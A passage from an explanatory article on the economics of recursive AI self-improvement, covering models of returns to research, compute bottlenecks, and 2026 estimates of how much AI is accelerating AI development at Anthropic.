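Kurzweil doubted that this kind of singularity would happen, because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. He thought past data fitted a double exponential, which rises extremely fast but is finite at every date.

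His basic equations assume that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. He considered this conservative because the gains from different innovations tend to multiply. For example, if a better circuit and a better algorithm each raise speed by some factor, together they raise it by the product of the two. But he made no allowance for good ideas becoming harder to find.

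### When each improvement is harder than the last

Economists who study the question now include that difficulty explicitly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, with A for the efficiency of software and R for research effort, a common version is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

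The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. If φ is 1, a fixed research staff raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage falls as the easier ideas run out. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

Together the exponents determine the returns to research:

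r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

If research effort grows steadily, efficiency grows r times as fast. In other words, each doubling of effort eventually brings r doublings of efficiency.

This makes Hanson's objection more precise. Yudkowsky's 1996 model works only if φ is 1, so that a larger staff shortens the doubling time. Hanson seems to have been right about the history, because Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

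But his facts don't rule out a runaway, because they don't determine r. Sandberg's 2010 figures show hardware performance growing a billionfold while the number of computer scientists grew twentyfold. That is 30 doublings of performance for 4.3 doublings of staff, which makes r about 7. The calculation is crude, since it counts all computer scientists and ignores what chip makers spent on equipment, but it shows that returns can be very high even when staff grows and the doubling time stays steady.

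Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. For simplicity, let λ be 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last but takes only 0.71 times as long. If the first takes a year, the next takes eight and a half months, then six months, then about four. The infinite series of doublings takes 3.4 years in total.

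If r is ½, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers take twice as long. The doublings take one year, then two, four and eight. Progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the work and their number keeps growing.

| Returns to research (r) | Research needed for each doubling ÷ previous doubling | Time for each doubling ÷ previous doubling | Time for all doublings, if the first takes a year |
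|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (Yudkowsky's model of 1996) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 9.2 years |
| 1 (Kurzweil's basic equations) | 2 | 1 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | No limit |

Software efficiency can't become infinite, because every task needs some minimum of computation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study by Davidson and Houlden (2025) for the research organization Forethought, includes this limit in its model. In the model, the course of an explosion depends on r, on how much automation speeds up research at the start, and on how far software is from its physical limits. If software could become only a thousand times more efficient, the explosion would end after ten doublings, which would take 3.3 years with an r of 2 and 6.3 years with an r of 1.2.

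### What are the returns to software research?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the evidence for Forethought in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work, along with a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and others, as finding that past software progress would not have accelerated by itself. That puts φ below 1, so a fixed staff of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. It leaves open what happens when better software also supplies more researchers, which depends on whether r is above 1. Erdil and colleagues found this possible, but their evidence was imperfect and differed between fields, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

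Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both are measured in logarithms, so tenfold growth counts twice as much as 3.2-fold growth. Research effort combines several inputs, each weighted by how much laboratories spend on it.

The data they collected are enough for a rough calculation. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Around a third of the cost of creating models went on researchers' salaries. If staff grows 2.5-fold with a weight of one third and computing grows 3.3-fold with a weight of two thirds, research effort grows 2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3), or about threefold, a year. The result then depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one accepts:

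| Source of the estimate | Growth of software efficiency per year | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, for the largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2.1 |

These values fall on both sides of 1, so the data are consistent with either a runaway or a gradual slowdown. The higher values may overstate the returns. If much of the gain appears only in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of it came from training bigger models and would not have followed from research alone. The figures for research effort are also weak, because staff counts include people who do no research and no public data show how much computing laboratories use to run AI models that help with research.

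Cunningham and colleagues also dropped the assumption that research effort rises in step with software efficiency. In their version, more efficient software produces more capable models, which in turn raise the productivity of research. The feedback is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability

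They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that for acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report put the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That would make the feedback about 60% as strong as it needs to be, but they found ample evidence that it was getting stronger and did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

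Feedback below the take-off threshold still speeds up progress. If staff and computing keep growing steadily, feedback with a strength of s eventually multiplies the rate of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − s). A strength of 0.5 doubles the rate, and 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast. At the threshold, a strength of 1, the formula has no finite answer because progress no longer settles at a steady rate. A laboratory whose rate of progress doubles may therefore still be below the threshold.

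A laboratory that passes the threshold also may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient cuts the total cost by just under half, and progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts".

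They also distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that affect the economy. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, without improving as much at other tasks. That would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but it might not drive the general technical change that the early writers meant by a singularity.

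### Can more researchers make up for a lack of computing?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and large experiments take a lot of it. This limits research even if the supply of AI researchers is unlimited. Better software can quickly increase the number of researchers, but more chips have to come from factories.

A few months before his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson (1998) described the general problem in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* Most production needs many inputs, he pointed out, so a dramatic improvement in one of them usually adds little to the final output. Even free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, because consumers pay mostly for transmitting the electricity. He expected other physical processes to limit how much the economy could gain from fast computers. In his model, explosive growth requires high returns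 even on the worst project that anyone invests in, so a new technology would have to improve nearly every kind of capital. He thought that all new technologies together might achieve this in about a century and a half.

Progress in AI research depends partly on how easily researchers can substitute for computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, researchers might manage with fewer experiments by choosing them better. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result.

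Suppose that a laboratory has 100 times as many researchers but the same computing, and that the two inputs were equally important to begin with. The standard formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research output with 100 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 10 times | Unlimited |
| ½ | 1.98 times | 2 times |

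Whitfill and Wu worked out when software could improve explosively with a fixed stock of computing, once AI can fully replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1, which is the same as r exceeding 1 when φ is below 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, researchers' contribution counts only in proportion to their share of research costs. With a share of one third, r would have to exceed 3, which is more than any value in the table of returns above.
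- If σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1. Ideas would have to become easier to find as software improves, so progress would run away even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu considered this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the behavior of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily computing can substitute for researchers, the more a company should respond by increasing its computing per researcher. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1, which suggests that a shortage of computing wouldn't prevent a runaway.

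The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of −0.10 when they counted how many such experiments a company could afford instead of its raw computing power. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

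Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant. But if it changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of such experiments in advance.

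That estimate also depends on how well researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts what will happen in the largest model, the same computing power allows a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treated this ability as fixed. AI would relax the limit if it could draw better conclusions from small tests than people can.

The limit may also rise over time, since a company that earns more from better models can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in one version of their model and find that it can drive acceleration even when software research alone would not, but they expect it to work more slowly.

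Human labor could also remain a bottleneck if AI can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software: it lets the same chips do more AI research, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model the tasks are complements, so running more copies of an AI helps less and less unless the human share shrinks. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those limits would stop an explosion.

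### How much is AI speeding up its own development?

Early automated research had only small effects on AI development. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu gave the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a way to cut the training time of language models by 1%. By autumn 2026, the effects were much larger.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of one laboratory. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities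 Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

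The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. That drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

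The speed-up for individual researchers has to be much larger than twofold, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on software. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's figures.
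2. Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, researchers have to work 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts the current requirement at about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This roughly matches Cotra's figure, which is encouraging, but people can easily misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra considers her figure very uncertain.

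Her calculation is also relevant to the dispute about experiments. If σ is ½ and the two inputs are equally important, adding researchers can at most double the research output from a given amount of computing. If AI has really made software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers and computing are probably better substitutes than Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies, or AI has made each experiment more useful.

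The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", changed its forecasts after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's numbers, in which progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

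They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several calculations support the earlier date. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, while extrapolating engineers' reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues' full model, restricted to simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. Requiring the histories to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves the date later, because growth between those two levels is usually faster in the model. These methods are not independent, since several rely on data from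 the same company. When a model assigns an observation such a low probability, either the model is missing something or the observation is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The new estimates also cast some doubt on the 9% figure that Cunningham and colleagues published in September. Lifland and colleagues infer that recent points on the capabilities index have each added more to research productivity than earlier points did. If this continues, the feedback could pass the 15% mark. But by the formula for steady growth, a pace 1.7 times the old one requires a feedback strength of only about 0.4. The strength could be higher if the acceleration is still building up, and the best evidence of that would be a pace that keeps rising while staff and computing grow no faster than before.

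### Does a fixed hardware threshold still have a role?

Whitfill and Wu's conditions for a software explosion depend on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how well researchers can substitute for experiments, not on any particular amount of computing power. A laboratory with twice the hardware could run twice as many AI researchers, so if they substitute well for experiments (a high σ), each doubling of efficiency would take half as long as it would on the original hardware. The explosion would then be over in half the time if r were 2, but if r were ½, each doubling would still take twice as long as the one before.

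Hardware sets the number of AI researchers at the start. Whitfill and Wu's model gives that number as A × K ÷ c, where K is the computing power available to run them and c is what one researcher needed when AI first matched people. If an AI researcher needs 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's figure for a brain, then 5,000 of them need 5 × 10^18. About 2,500 H100 chips can supply that at peak speed, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI alone had in 2025. By this measure, the hardware for a large automated laboratory existed well before the software.

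If large experiments are the bottleneck, hardware matters much more, and the amount required rises as models grow. A laboratory that makes its largest training run ten times bigger needs ten times as much research computing to run the same number of full-size tests.

There might still be a fixed minimum of computing power below which a program can't contribute to research at all. Yudkowsky meant this kind of minimum when he wrote that reaching the Transcend Point would take some basic amount of power. The models of 2025 and 2026 don't estimate it, because they start from AI that can already do research.

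Anthropic's safety policy now uses a threshold based on the rate of progress instead. The threshold is met if capabilities are advancing, or will soon advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
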